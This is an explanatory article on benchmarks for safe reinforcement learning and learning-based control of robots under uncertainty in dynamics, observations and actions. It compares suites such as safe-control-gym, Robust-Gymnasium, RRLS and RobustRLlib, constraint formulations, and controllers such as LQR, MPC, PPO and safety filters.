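# Benchmarks for safe learning-based control under uncertainty in dynamics, observations and actions

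## What does it mean to test a controller under uncertainty?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, many times a second. Control engineers traditionally derive the rule from equations of motion. Learning-based control uses data to correct those equations or to find the rule itself by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning (RL). Safe learning-based control adds limits that the system must stay within, such as a drone's minimum height above the ground.

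The equations and data used to design a controller never match the real machine exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021), a review of control theory and RL, lists the usual reasons: an imperfect model of the robot, noisy sensors, and surroundings that nobody has fully described. For example, a robot may carry a load whose mass distribution nobody has measured. A benchmark reproduces such mismatches in simulation so that researchers can test different controllers under the same conditions and compare how well each does the task and how often it breaks a safety limit.

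### Once round the feedback loop

These simulations advance in short time steps, numbered $k$. At each step the system has a state $x_k$, a list of numbers that describes its current motion. For a drone that moves only up and down, these are height and vertical speed. The controller receives a sensor reading of the state, called the observation, and computes an action $u_k$ (engineers say "input"), which for the drone is the total thrust of the rotors. The simulator then computes the next state from the current state and the action. RL researchers call the controller a policy, meaning the rule that maps observations to actions, and write it $\pi$.

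Brunke and colleagues write the physics as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $w_k$ is random noise. They split $f$ into a nominal model, which holds the designer's prior knowledge, and an unknown remainder.

Disturbances can enter this loop through the observation, the action or the dynamics. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, assign a separate "disruptor" to each. With the disruptors written in, one turn of the loop reads

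$$y_k = D_s(x_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k), \qquad \tilde u_k = D_a(u_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \tilde u_k, w_k).$$

$D_s$ corrupts the reading before it reaches the controller, and $D_a$ corrupts the command on its way to the motors. Dynamics uncertainty means that a mass, a length or an outside force makes $f$ itself differ from what the controller's design or training assumed. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust RL algorithms, adds delays in the control loop and changes in a scene's appearance.

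The simplest machine in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a drone that moves only vertically, shows why it matters whether uncertainty enters through the dynamics, the actions or the observations. The drone's height $z$ obeys $\ddot z = T/m - g$, with thrust $T$, mass $m$ and gravity $g$, so it hovers when $T = mg$. If the real drone is 10% heavier than the nominal mass $\bar m$, the thrust $\bar m g$ that should hold it still lets it accelerate downwards at $g/11$, about 0.9 metres per second squared. An error $\delta$ in the executed thrust also has an immediate physical effect, changing the acceleration by $\delta/m$. An error in the height reading affects the drone's motion only through the controller's response to it.

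That response involves a trade-off. Suppose the controller adds $K$ times the height error, plus some damping, to the nominal hover thrust. The overweight drone then settles $(m-\bar m)g/K$ below its target, and a reading error $n$ changes the thrust by $Kn$. Doubling $K$ halves the sag but doubles the effect of sensor noise. A controller can therefore cope well with a wrong mass but badly with a poor sensor, and Chen and colleagues warn that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily extend to others.

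### Stabilisation and tracking

In stabilisation, the controller brings a system to an equilibrium, a state in which it can rest, and keeps it there. The standard example is the cart-pole, in which the controller pushes a cart left or right along a rail to keep a pole hinged on top from falling. The state has four components (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning rate), and the action is a single force.

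In a tracking task, the controller has to follow a moving target. For example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) may have to follow a circle or a figure of eight. Benchmarks often confine it to a vertical plane, where two thrusts, one from each pair of rotors, steer it. The rotors push only along the drone's axis, so it has to tilt to move sideways, which reduces its lift. A linear approximation of the physics is usually adequate near a single equilibrium, but a fast path takes the quadrotor through states where that approximation is poor. Any delay in the control loop also increases the quadrotor's distance from the target.

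### Return, cost and two ways to write a limit

At every step the simulation gives a reward $r(x_k,u_k)$, a number that measures how well the task is going. The return is the sum of rewards over one episode, which is one run from start to finish. Average return is the mean return over many episodes, usually over several seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a training run) and sometimes over several disturbance sizes.

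To interpret a return, one must know how the reward is defined. Yuan and colleagues offer two rewards for the cart-pole. One gives 1 for each step on which the pole is upright, so a return of 200 means that the pole stayed up for 200 steps. The other is the negative of a quadratic penalty on distance from the target and control effort, so the best possible return is zero. Control engineers call such a penalty a "cost", but in safe RL the word usually means a signal, separate from reward, that records constraint violations.

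The most common way to combine reward and cost is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With $C$ for the cost at each step and $d$ for a budget, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states, noise and any randomness in the policy. Many algorithms also discount later steps by multiplying the terms at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

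Control theory more often states a limit step by step:

$$c(x_k,u_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

For a drone that must stay above half a metre, $c$ is 0.5 minus its height in metres. The two forms are connected if $C$ is 1 when $c$ is positive and 0 otherwise, because the CMDP then limits the expected number of steps that violate the constraint.

Policies that satisfy the same CMDP can behave very differently. Suppose the budget is an average of five violating steps per episode. One policy breaks the limit for five steps in every episode. Another never breaks it in nine episodes out of ten, but breaks it for fifty steps in the tenth. Both average five, so both satisfy the CMDP, but both fail the per-step constraint. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives cases where only the per-step form makes sense. A car must not collide with another car,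 and a robot holding a glass must not let go until the glass is over a stable surface, however few violations occur in other episodes.

An intermediate constraint limits the probability of any violation during an episode. If that limit is 10%, the policy with the rare bad episode passes and the policy with five violations in every episode fails. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) relates these constraints through an inequality: the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. Limiting the expected number of violating steps to 0.1 per episode therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 10%, but also rules out some policies that would have met the 10% limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also explains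 that the formulations are not equivalent, and describes the expected total as a common formulation in the field.

It is popular because expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, as Wachi and colleagues explain, so an algorithm that estimates one can estimate the other. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stricter form, maximizing expected return subject to a state constraint at every time step. Hard guarantees for this form generally require a known bound on the disturbance. Gaussian noise has no such bound, so if it acts directly on the state, no controller can guarantee a bounded position at every step.

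### Fresh noise, a fixed error, an adversary

Disturbances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty depending on how they vary over time. Some benchmarks draw new noise at every step to simulate, for example, a noisy sensor. Others draw a parameter such as pole length once and keep it fixed for the whole episode.

Suppose an unwanted vertical acceleration acts on the drone for 250 steps and nothing corrects it. If each step brings independent noise with mean zero, the pushes partly cancel, and the typical error in speed grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 16 times the effect of one push. A constant push of the same size adds up to 250 times that effect, but it is easier to learn. Because it is the same at every step, a controller that updates its model during flight can estimate it and compensate, whereas past independent noise gives no information about the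 next draw.

An adversary selects the disturbance that hurts most, within a permitted set. Robust RL writes this as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; J(\pi; f),$$

where $J$ is expected return and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted dynamics. The adversary need not confine itself to the physics. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker can act on any component of the decision process, from the observation function to the transitions between states. Everything depends on the size of the set: if it includes a downward push greater than the rotors' spare thrust, every controller loses height.

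Researchers rarely compute the true minimum return. Instead, they search for damaging disturbances by training a second neural network or by some other method. Gu and colleagues used a large language model, which received the task description, the current state and the reward, and output a false state. On a simulated four-legged robot, these false states reduced performance more than uniform random noise did. A "worst-case" return from any such search is the lowest return the search found, and the true minimum may be lower.

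### Disturbances in training and at test

A test result also depends on the conditions the controller trained under. Gu and colleagues separate "in-training" evaluation, where the disturbance is present during both training and testing, from "post-training" evaluation, where it appears only during testing. They tried both on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the state or the action. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the policy had trained without it. In the same study, one safe RL algorithm did better on a simulated walker with disturbance than without. This is at most a hint that disturbance in training doesn't always hurt performance, since it comes from one algorithm on one robot.

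Post-training evaluation measures how a policy handles conditions it did not train on, while in-training evaluation measures how well the learning algorithm can prepare for a known type of uncertainty. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many copies of the system with randomly drawn masses, lengths or friction, makes this distinction less clear because a test mass may fall inside or outside the training range. Model-based controllers also vary in how they are prepared, since a designer may supply a nominal model with the right or wrong mass and may or may not supply a bound on the disturbance. If one controller has trained on the noise and another has a correct model, comparing them tests their preparation as much as their methods.

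A controller can also violate constraints while it is learning. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that become safe only once learning has converged from methods that respect the constraint throughout training. Crashes during training do no damage in simulation, and a score based on the finished policy does not count them.

### The controllers

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) approximates the physics as linear and minimises a quadratic penalty on error and effort. The resulting feedback law, $u = u^{\text{ref}} - K(x - x^{\text{ref}})$, takes little compute to run but has no built-in way to handle constraints.

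At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict the system's states a short time ahead and finds the lowest-penalty sequence of actions that keeps those states within the constraints. It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation from the new state. Gaussian-process MPC (GP-MPC) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction, to learn the part of the physics that the nominal model leaves out. It keeps further from the constraints where the margin is wider.

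Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are general-purpose RL algorithms that don't enforce constraints. Both train a neural network to map observations to actions without using a model of the dynamics. PPO learns from newly collected experience and clips its training objective to discourage large changes to the policy. SAC reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for randomness in its actions to keep it exploring.

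Lagrangian safe RL attaches a price $\lambda$ to cost and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the expected total cost. The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it has room to spare. Because a single $\lambda$ responds to an average, the method in its basic form aims at the CMDP constraint and not at the per-step one.

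Adversarially trained RL puts the min-max problem into practice. In robust adversarial RL (RARL), as Brunke and colleagues describe it, training alternates between a network that learns to control the system and another that learns to destabilise it.

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the motors. It replaces the proposed action $u^{\text{learn}}$ with the closest action that keeps the system in a safe set $\Omega$:

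$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \; \|u - u^{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} \in \Omega \text{ for every disturbance within the assumed bound.}$$

The filter can make almost any learned controller safer, but Brunke and colleagues note that the controller may keep issuing commands that would cross the limit, and perform poorly as a result. The guarantee also covers only the uncertainty that the designer built into the filter. If the observation is wrong, the filter checks the wrong state. Disturbances to the action occur after this check, so the motors may execute a different command from the one the filter approved.

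## Which benchmark suites inject uncertainty, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark needs both a safety limit and a disturbance to show whether a safety filter fails under a false reading or an altered command. Most suites have only one of the two.

The safe RL suite AI Safety Gridworlds (DeepMind, 2017) consists of small two-dimensional grids that an agent moves through square by square. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) uses simulated physics instead, with tasks in which a point-shaped robot, a car or a quadruped must reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) added walking and running robots. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) moved similar tasks onto GPUs, which made training up to 200 times faster.

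Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have built suites with disturbances. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), varies the physics of six simulated robots. Robust-Gymnasium followed in 2025 and RobustRLlib in 2026.

Safe-control-gym and Google's Real-World RL suite have both included constraints and disturbances from the start. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, describes the Google suite.

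| Suite | Year | Tasks | Constraints | Dynamics | Observations | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | 2017 | Navigation on a grid | On the state | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Safety Gym | 2019 | Goal, button and push tasks, three robots | On the state | Adversaries only | – | – | – |
| Real-World RL suite | 2020 | Cart-pole swing-up, humanoid walking and others | On the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
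| safe-control-gym | 2021 | Stabilisation and tracking, cart-pole and quadrotors | On state and input, at every step | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | Navigation and locomotion | Cost | – | – | – | – |
| RRLS | 2024 | Six robot tasks | None | Yes | – | Optional | – |
| Robust-Gymnasium | 2025 | Over 60 | In nine tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CRAX | 2026 | Eight, at three levels each | Cost budget | – | – | – | – |
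| RobustRLlib | 2026 | Locomotion, manipulation, navigation, vehicles | Cost budget in some tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym rows follow a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, and the Safety-Gymnasium row follows the description by Tomilin and colleagues. A dash means that these descriptions, or the suite's own, list no built-in disturbance of that kind. Users can still add one with a wrapper, a layer of code between the simulator and the controller.

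Some entries depend on what one counts. Chen and colleagues credit the Real-World RL suite with disturbing three of the four quantities. Their count may be lower than the one here because they include only disturbances with published results and treat delay as a separate category, and the reward disturbance in the suite's combined tasks is a delay. The action entry for RRLS refers to an optional wrapper, which the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists among the suite's features. The standard RRLS settings change only physical parameters and outside forces.

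### Costs without noise, noise without costs

The split arises because a CMDP does not require the test environment to differ from the training environment, and the max-min objective of robust RL has no cost term.

CRAX is a safe RL suite whose cost signals record collisions, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with a forbidden limb and leaving a permitted region. A policy counts as safe if its total cost stays below 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues make the higher levels of the navigation task harder by shrinking the goals and adding more hazards of more kinds. A spider-like robot has to keep one more leg off the ground at each level. None of these changes reduces sensor accuracy or motor reliability.

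RRLS makes its six tasks difficult by changing the physics in the MuJoCo simulator. The tasks range from a pole on a cart, with one action and four readings, to a humanoid that must stand up, with 17 actions and 376 readings. Users can vary one, two or three physical parameters at once. In the two harder settings, the humanoid's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16, a factor of 160. A second group of settings, from the RARL method, applies destabilising forces at chosen points on the robot.

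In RRLS, a given torso mass applies to every state, as it would on a real machine, so the parameter sets are not "rectangular", as Zouitine and colleagues point out. In a rectangular set, an adversary can choose the worst physics separately for every state and action. This simplifies the mathematics but allows a robot to be heavy while it climbs and light while it brakes.

Omitting either costs or noise matters because noise can affect cost far more than return. Suppose a running robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step above a speed limit, with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, so it may exceed the limit on 2.5% of steps. If its speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second, it meets the budget by averaging about 0.1 metres per second below the limit. Reward increases with speed, so training pushes the robot towards that margin. If noise at test time doubles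 this standard deviation, the average speed and the return can stay the same, but the robot exceeds the limit on about 16% of steps and its cost rises from 25 to about 160. A suite without costs would not detect this increase, and a suite without noise would not produce it.

Chen and colleagues compared domain randomisation with SPiDR, which also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, in their own test of a robot arm operating a drawer. Both methods reached 99.6% on the task, but the domain randomisation policy never stayed within its joint-limit cost budget, while the SPiDR policy did so in 84% of episodes.

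The Real-World RL suite (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2020) had already brought constraints and disturbances into one package. One set of its benchmark tasks combines many of the difficulties of running RL on real machines. These tasks change physical parameters, add dimensions to the state, repeat actions, and delay observations, actions and rewards. They also add noise to readings and commands, and make sensors stick or drop out. Both learners tested performed drastically worse even at the mildest setting, but neither had any special provision for such conditions, so the result is little evidence of what a robust method could achieve. The combined tasks also leave out the suite's safety constraints.

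### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues presented Robust-Gymnasium at ICLR in 2025. Each test combines a task with one or more disruptors, and each disruptor has a mode and a timing.

Two of the three disruptors can also change the reward. The observation disruptor can falsify the reward that the learner receives, which can mislead training but does not affect a policy that has stopped learning. The environment disruptor can change the task's true reward function.

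Two of the four modes, random and adversarial disturbance, work with every disruptor. Random disturbance adds Gaussian or uniform noise, while in adversarial disturbance another algorithm chooses the change within a permitted range. The other two modes apply only to the environment. An internal dynamic shift alters the robot's body, for example by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance alters the robot's surroundings through wind, friction, a displaced table or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

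A disruptor can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments. Users can apply it throughout training or only at test time, and can combine several disruptors.

The tasks come from eleven existing families and include simple games, legged robots, mazes, robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and twelve tasks in which several agents cooperate. Nine tasks have safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a requirement not to fall. In the paper's task lists, the safety tasks can have disturbed states, actions and rewards, but only the standard MuJoCo robots can have disturbed dynamics. Even the broadest robust RL suite of 2025 therefore lists no task that combines a safety constraint with disturbed dynamics, such as a robot with the wrong mass.

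The ranges can also be one-sided. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, one setting draws gravity uniformly from Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared up to 19.82, which averages about one and a half times Earth's gravity. A policy that does well there has coped with stronger gravity, but the setting doesn't test it in weaker gravity.

### Tests of PPO

The HalfCheetah test described earlier used PPO. Gu and colleagues ran three seeds for such single-agent tests and plot the results as curves, without giving final returns in the text. Noise of 0.1 or 0.15 clearly lowers performance, but the size of the drop is hard to compare with other studies.

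An inconsistency in the paper also makes the test harder to repeat. In the description of the HalfCheetah experiment, 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, but in the paper's general definition of the noise, the same parameter is a variance. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, or about three times as much noise.

The same amount of noise also has different effects on different readings. HalfCheetah's 17 readings are a mix of positions and velocities. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle is almost six degrees, but an error of 0.1 radians per second is only 2% of the speed of a joint turning at 5 radians per second. RobustRLlib has an option to scale the noise to each reading's usual spread, so "10% noise" means roughly the same thing for all of them.

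In further tests on the Ant, Gu and colleagues disturbed PPO's actions every 50 steps at strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and its reward fell further as the strength increased. Disturbing the state every 50 steps hurt performance more than disturbing it every 100 steps. OMPO, an algorithm designed to be robust to changing dynamics, also did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied on the Ant, and when the body shape of a hopping robot varied.

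The results of the adversarial test with a large language model should be read with caution. The model was told to act as an adversary, but also to revise the state "slightly" and to "improve the learning algorithm's robustness", rather than to find the most damaging false state. The random noise in the comparison was also unusual. It was drawn from a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.8, so it was always positive and amounted to a constant sensor offset of 0.5 plus zero-centred noise with a standard deviation of 0.17. The language model did more damage than this noise, but the test does not show how it compares with noise centred on zero or with a trained adversary.

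### Can a disturbance help?

Gu and colleagues also tested two safe RL algorithms on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Before each update, CRPO checks whether its estimated cost is within the limit. If it is, CRPO takes a step that improves reward, and otherwise one that reduces cost. PCRPO, a later variant, can blend the two directions, and in this test its settings appear to weight reward by 0.4 and cost by 0.6.

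Both algorithms trained and ran with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3) on either the action or the cost signal they observed. CRPO's performance fell quickly. PCRPO coped better and, as mentioned earlier, did better with disturbance than without. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances during training may improve overall performance.

For action noise, this explanation is plausible. Random changes to its commands make the robot try movements it would otherwise miss, much as SAC's bonus for randomness does. Noise on the observed cost does not directly affect movement. It changes only the algorithm's estimate of how safe the robot is. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and noise makes it look lower, the algorithm may pursue reward when it should be reducing cost. Reward could then rise because violations rise. Ruling this out would require the true cost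 alongside each return, but the written account mentions only better "performance".

Other results in the paper are evidence against a general benefit from noise. CRPO got worse under the same noise that seemed to help PCRPO. PPO got worse on HalfCheetah even when it had trained with the noise. In an additional Walker2d test with observation noise of 0.3, the reward of both CRPO and PCRPO fell. PPO policies that had trained with noisy rewards did seem to do better when tested without noise, but that experiment involves a different algorithm, robot and signal, so it can't explain the PCRPO result.

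The PCRPO test cannot settle the question because noise was present in both training and testing, so any benefit from noisy training cannot be separated from any harm from noisy testing. A direct test would train PCRPO with and without noise, run both groups of policies in the same clean environment, and report return and true cost for each. It would also need more seeds. With three runs per condition, all three disturbed runs would beat all three undisturbed runs one time in twenty by luck alone. The experiment had eight chances to produce such a result, because it covered two algorithms, two signals and two noise levels.

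A larger comparison by Chen and colleagues supports the weaker claim that training under disturbance seems to help in disturbed tests. Across 220 disturbance settings, robust methods, several of which train under disturbance, scored 10.3 points more than standard RL under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points more under the strongest, with returns normalized across tasks. The PCRPO result is too limited to show whether such training also improves a policy for undisturbed conditions.

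### Disturbances that few suites cover

Delay is the clearest gap. Chen and colleagues compared seven RL libraries and benchmarks and found tests of delay only in the Real-World RL suite and their own RobustRLlib. Gu and colleagues mention time delay as a possible cause of wrong readings but do not test it in their experiments. In safe-control-gym, the built-in disturbances to readings and commands are white noise, steps and impulses.

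Adding noise to observations doesn't reproduce the effect of delay. If a drone flies at 3 metres per second and its position reading is 50 milliseconds old, the reading is 15 centimetres behind the drone. The error always points backwards along the path and grows with speed, so averaging several readings doesn't remove it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, delay cut a hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction during a hop makes the robot fall.

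RobustRLlib represents delay by giving the controller an old observation, executing an old action, or changing how long the simulator holds each action. It interpolates between stored observations so that a delay shorter than one control step does not round down to zero.

Even fewer suites simulate dropped readings. The Real-World RL suite includes both dropped and stuck sensors. Chen and colleagues mention missing feedback as a kind of observation shift, but their index of disturbances includes none that drops or freezes a reading. Stuck sensors matter for safety because they can keep reporting a harmless value while the robot approaches a limit.

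Correlated noise, in which each error resembles the one before, lies between fresh noise and a fixed error. A simple version is

$$n_{k+1} = \rho\, n_k + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, $\sigma$ sets the size of the error and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how long it persists. At $\rho = 0$ every error is new, and at $\rho = 1$ the error never changes. Gusts of wind and drifting sensors behave more like the cases in between.

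In the earlier example of 250 unwanted pushes on a drone, with typical pushes of the same size, the typical speed error is about 16 times the effect of one push if the pushes are independent, about 68 times if $\rho = 0.9$, and 250 times if the push is constant. A test with independent noise can therefore make a disturbance look much milder than it would be if it persisted for a few steps.

Several suites cover both extremes or come close. RobustRLlib can hold a sensor offset constant for a whole episode or vary a disturbance along a ramp or sine wave, and Robust-Gymnasium varies gravity and body shape along sine waves during training. Both also offer independent noise at each step. Neither paper lists random noise that is correlated over time, as in the equation above, among its standard disturbances.

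Tests that combine several sources of uncertainty are also uncommon. Robust-Gymnasium lets users combine disruptors, but its main experiments disturb one part of the loop at a time. RobustRLlib does report combined tests. Chen and colleagues combined changes in physical parameters, motor behaviour, outside forces and delay for the hopping robot. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they combined changes in dynamics, observations and control rate with a displaced goal. They tested the strongest online method, which learns by interacting with the simulator, and the strongest offline method, which learns from recorded data. Both scored less than half of what they had without disturbances, and the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance in it. These scores measure return, so they do not show how often the robots would have broken a safety limit.

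## How do stabilisation and tracking tasks inject noise?

Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym around three unstable systems: a cart-pole, a drone that moves only up and down (the 1D quadrotor) and a drone that flies in a vertical plane (the 2D quadrotor). Their equations are simple enough to trace a disturbance through by hand. PyBullet, an open-source physics engine, can simulate their motion in one-millisecond steps. *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 8*, a university assignment by Toussaint and Hönig (2024), also lists a 3D quadrotor among the default systems.

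### Equations of motion

The 1D quadrotor's equation, $\ddot z = T/m - g$, has no term that pulls the drone back to a particular height, so an error in thrust builds up first in the speed and then in the position.

The 2D quadrotor has six state components, $[x, \dot x, z, \dot z, \theta, \dot\theta]$, where $x$ is horizontal position and $\theta$ is tilt. Its inputs are the thrusts $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the two rotor pairs:

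$$\ddot x = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}.$$

The sum of the thrusts lifts the drone and their difference turns it. $I_{yy}$ is the moment of inertia, which measures resistance to turning, and $d$ is the lever arm, equal to the drone's arm length divided by $\sqrt 2$.

On a small drone, the tilt is far more sensitive to thrust errors than the height is. For example, a drone might weigh 30 grams and have a lever arm of 3 centimetres and a moment of inertia of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ kg m². If one rotor pair produces 1% too much thrust at hover, the drone accelerates upwards at only 0.05 m/s², but its angular acceleration is 2.9 rad/s². Without correction, it tilts 21 degrees in half a second.

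For the cart-pole, the state is $[x, \dot x, \theta, \dot\theta]$ and the input is a horizontal force $F$ on the cart. With cart mass $m_c$, pole mass $m_p$, total mass $M = m_c + m_p$ and a pole of length $2l$, the frictionless equations are

$$M\ddot x + m_p l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta = F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta, \qquad
\ddot\theta = \frac{Mg\sin\theta - (F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta)\cos\theta}{l\left(\tfrac43 M - m_p\cos^2\theta\right)}.$$

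The minus sign before the term with $F$ means that a push to the right tips the pole to the left. To move the cart right, a controller therefore has to push it left briefly so the pole leans right, then push the cart right to follow the pole.

Small tilts also grow by themselves. For a one-metre pole with a tenth of the cart's mass, an uncorrected tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a second. With a pole a quarter as long, the same growth takes half the time, so the controller has to react faster when the pole is shorter.

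### References and the quadratic cost

For stabilisation, the suite supplies a target state $x^{\text{ref}}$ and the input $u^{\text{ref}}$ that holds the machine there. The 1D quadrotor's target is a fixed height with zero speed, held by a thrust of $mg$. The 2D quadrotor hovers level with half of $mg$ from each rotor pair, and the cart-pole needs no force when the pole is exactly upright.

For tracking, the suite generates a path in the shape of a circle, sine wave, figure of eight or square, with a target state and input for every step. Even without noise, some paths are impossible to follow exactly. For example, a square path at constant speed would require the drone to change direction instantly at each corner.

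Yuan and colleagues score both tasks with the same quadratic cost over an episode of $L$ steps:

$$J^Q = \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^T Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^T R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

$Q$ and $R$ are weight matrices. When they are diagonal, each weight multiplies one squared error, which puts errors in metres, radians and newtons on a common scale.

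The weights also determine how strongly an LQR controller reacts to an error. For the 1D quadrotor, let $q_z$ and $q_v$ be the weights on height and speed, and $r$ the weight on thrust per unit of mass. In continuous time, LQR gives the feedback gains

$$k_p = \sqrt{q_z/r}, \qquad k_d = \sqrt{q_v/r + 2k_p}.$$

Weights of 256, 32 and 1 give $k_p = 16$ and $k_d = 8$. The controller responds to a height error of 10 centimetres with an acceleration of 1.6 m/s², and to a speed error of 0.1 m/s with 0.8 m/s². Quadrupling the weight on height doubles $k_p$, and so doubles the response to a false height reading.

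A drone whose mass differs from the nominal value can incur a higher cost even when it is exactly on target. If $u^{\text{ref}}$ is the hover thrust for the nominal mass, a drone 10% heavier needs 10% more thrust than the reference to hover, and the $R$ term penalises the difference at every step.

### Rewards

Yuan and colleagues' default RL reward is the negated cost, $-J^Q$. They also add the target position to the RL agent's state, because the agent could not otherwise follow the target in a tracking task. Cart-pole stabilisation has an alternative reward of 1 for each step the pole stays within a maximum angle of upright, and the episode ends when the pole exceeds that angle. The return is therefore the same for a pole that barely moves and one that swings almost to the limit.

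Researchers also use an exponentiated reward with the suite. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a study of drones that train with a safety filter switched on, used

$$r_k = \exp\left(-2\,\lVert p_k - p_k^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the drone's position. The reward is 1 on target, 0.98 at a distance of 10 centimetres, 0.14 at 1 metre and almost 0 at 2 metres. The largest possible return equals the number of steps.

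The exponentiated and quadratic rewards can rank the same flights differently. Suppose one drone is always half a metre off target, while another is on target for three quarters of its steps and a metre off for the rest. Their average squared position error is the same, 0.25 m², so a quadratic cost on position alone scores them equally. The exponentiated reward averages 0.61 per step for the steady drone and 0.78 for the erratic one. With a safety limit 0.75 metres from the target, the erratic drone would break the limit on a quarter of its steps and still earn the higher reward.

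Ending an episode early also has opposite effects under the two rewards. With a negated cost, it stops the penalties, so a pole that falls quickly can score better than one that wobbles to the end. With the exponentiated reward, a drone that crashes loses any reward it could have received in the remaining steps.

Published results do not always make clear which reward was used. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), a series of cart-pole tests, describes a negative quadratic return but reports that it drops to zero when controllers fail. Zero is the best possible value of a negated cost, so the plots must show another quantity, and an exponentiated reward would fit. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports positive returns for the quadrotor tasks, which also rules out the negated cost.

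### The symbolic model and the constraints

Gym, the standard interface between RL algorithms and simulators, originally gave a controller observations and rewards but no equations. The Dynamic Systems Lab, which developed safe-control-gym, says on its *safe robot learning* page that Gym's lack of analytical models and constraint specifications limits its appeal to control researchers.

Yuan and colleagues added a symbolic model, a version of the equations that software can differentiate, written in the open-source tool CasADi. At the start of each episode, the environment returns the dynamics, the cost, any constraints, the references and the initial state. LQR needs derivatives of the dynamics at the target. For the hovering 2D quadrotor, the derivative of horizontal acceleration with respect to tilt is $g$, so a tilt of 0.1 radians produces a sideways acceleration of about 1 m/s².

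The symbolic model is separate from the PyBullet simulation, so an experimenter can create dynamics uncertainty by changing either one. They can change the simulated drone's mass without updating the model, or keep the drone the same and give the controller a model with the wrong mass. The second method has no effect on a PPO policy, because the policy does not use the model.

The suite's constraints take the per-step form $c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0$. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the suite's 2D quadrotor with a height limit of $0.5 \le z \le 1.5$, which becomes two constraints in this form, one for each bound.

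Users can write linear, bounded or quadratic constraints on the state, the input or both. MPC can plan with the symbolic expressions, while an RL algorithm can take the constraint values that the environment returns after each step and turn them into a cost. Input constraints need care when there is action noise, because the commanded thrust may be within the limit while the executed thrust is outside it. The definition uses a single $u_i$ for both the commanded and the executed input.

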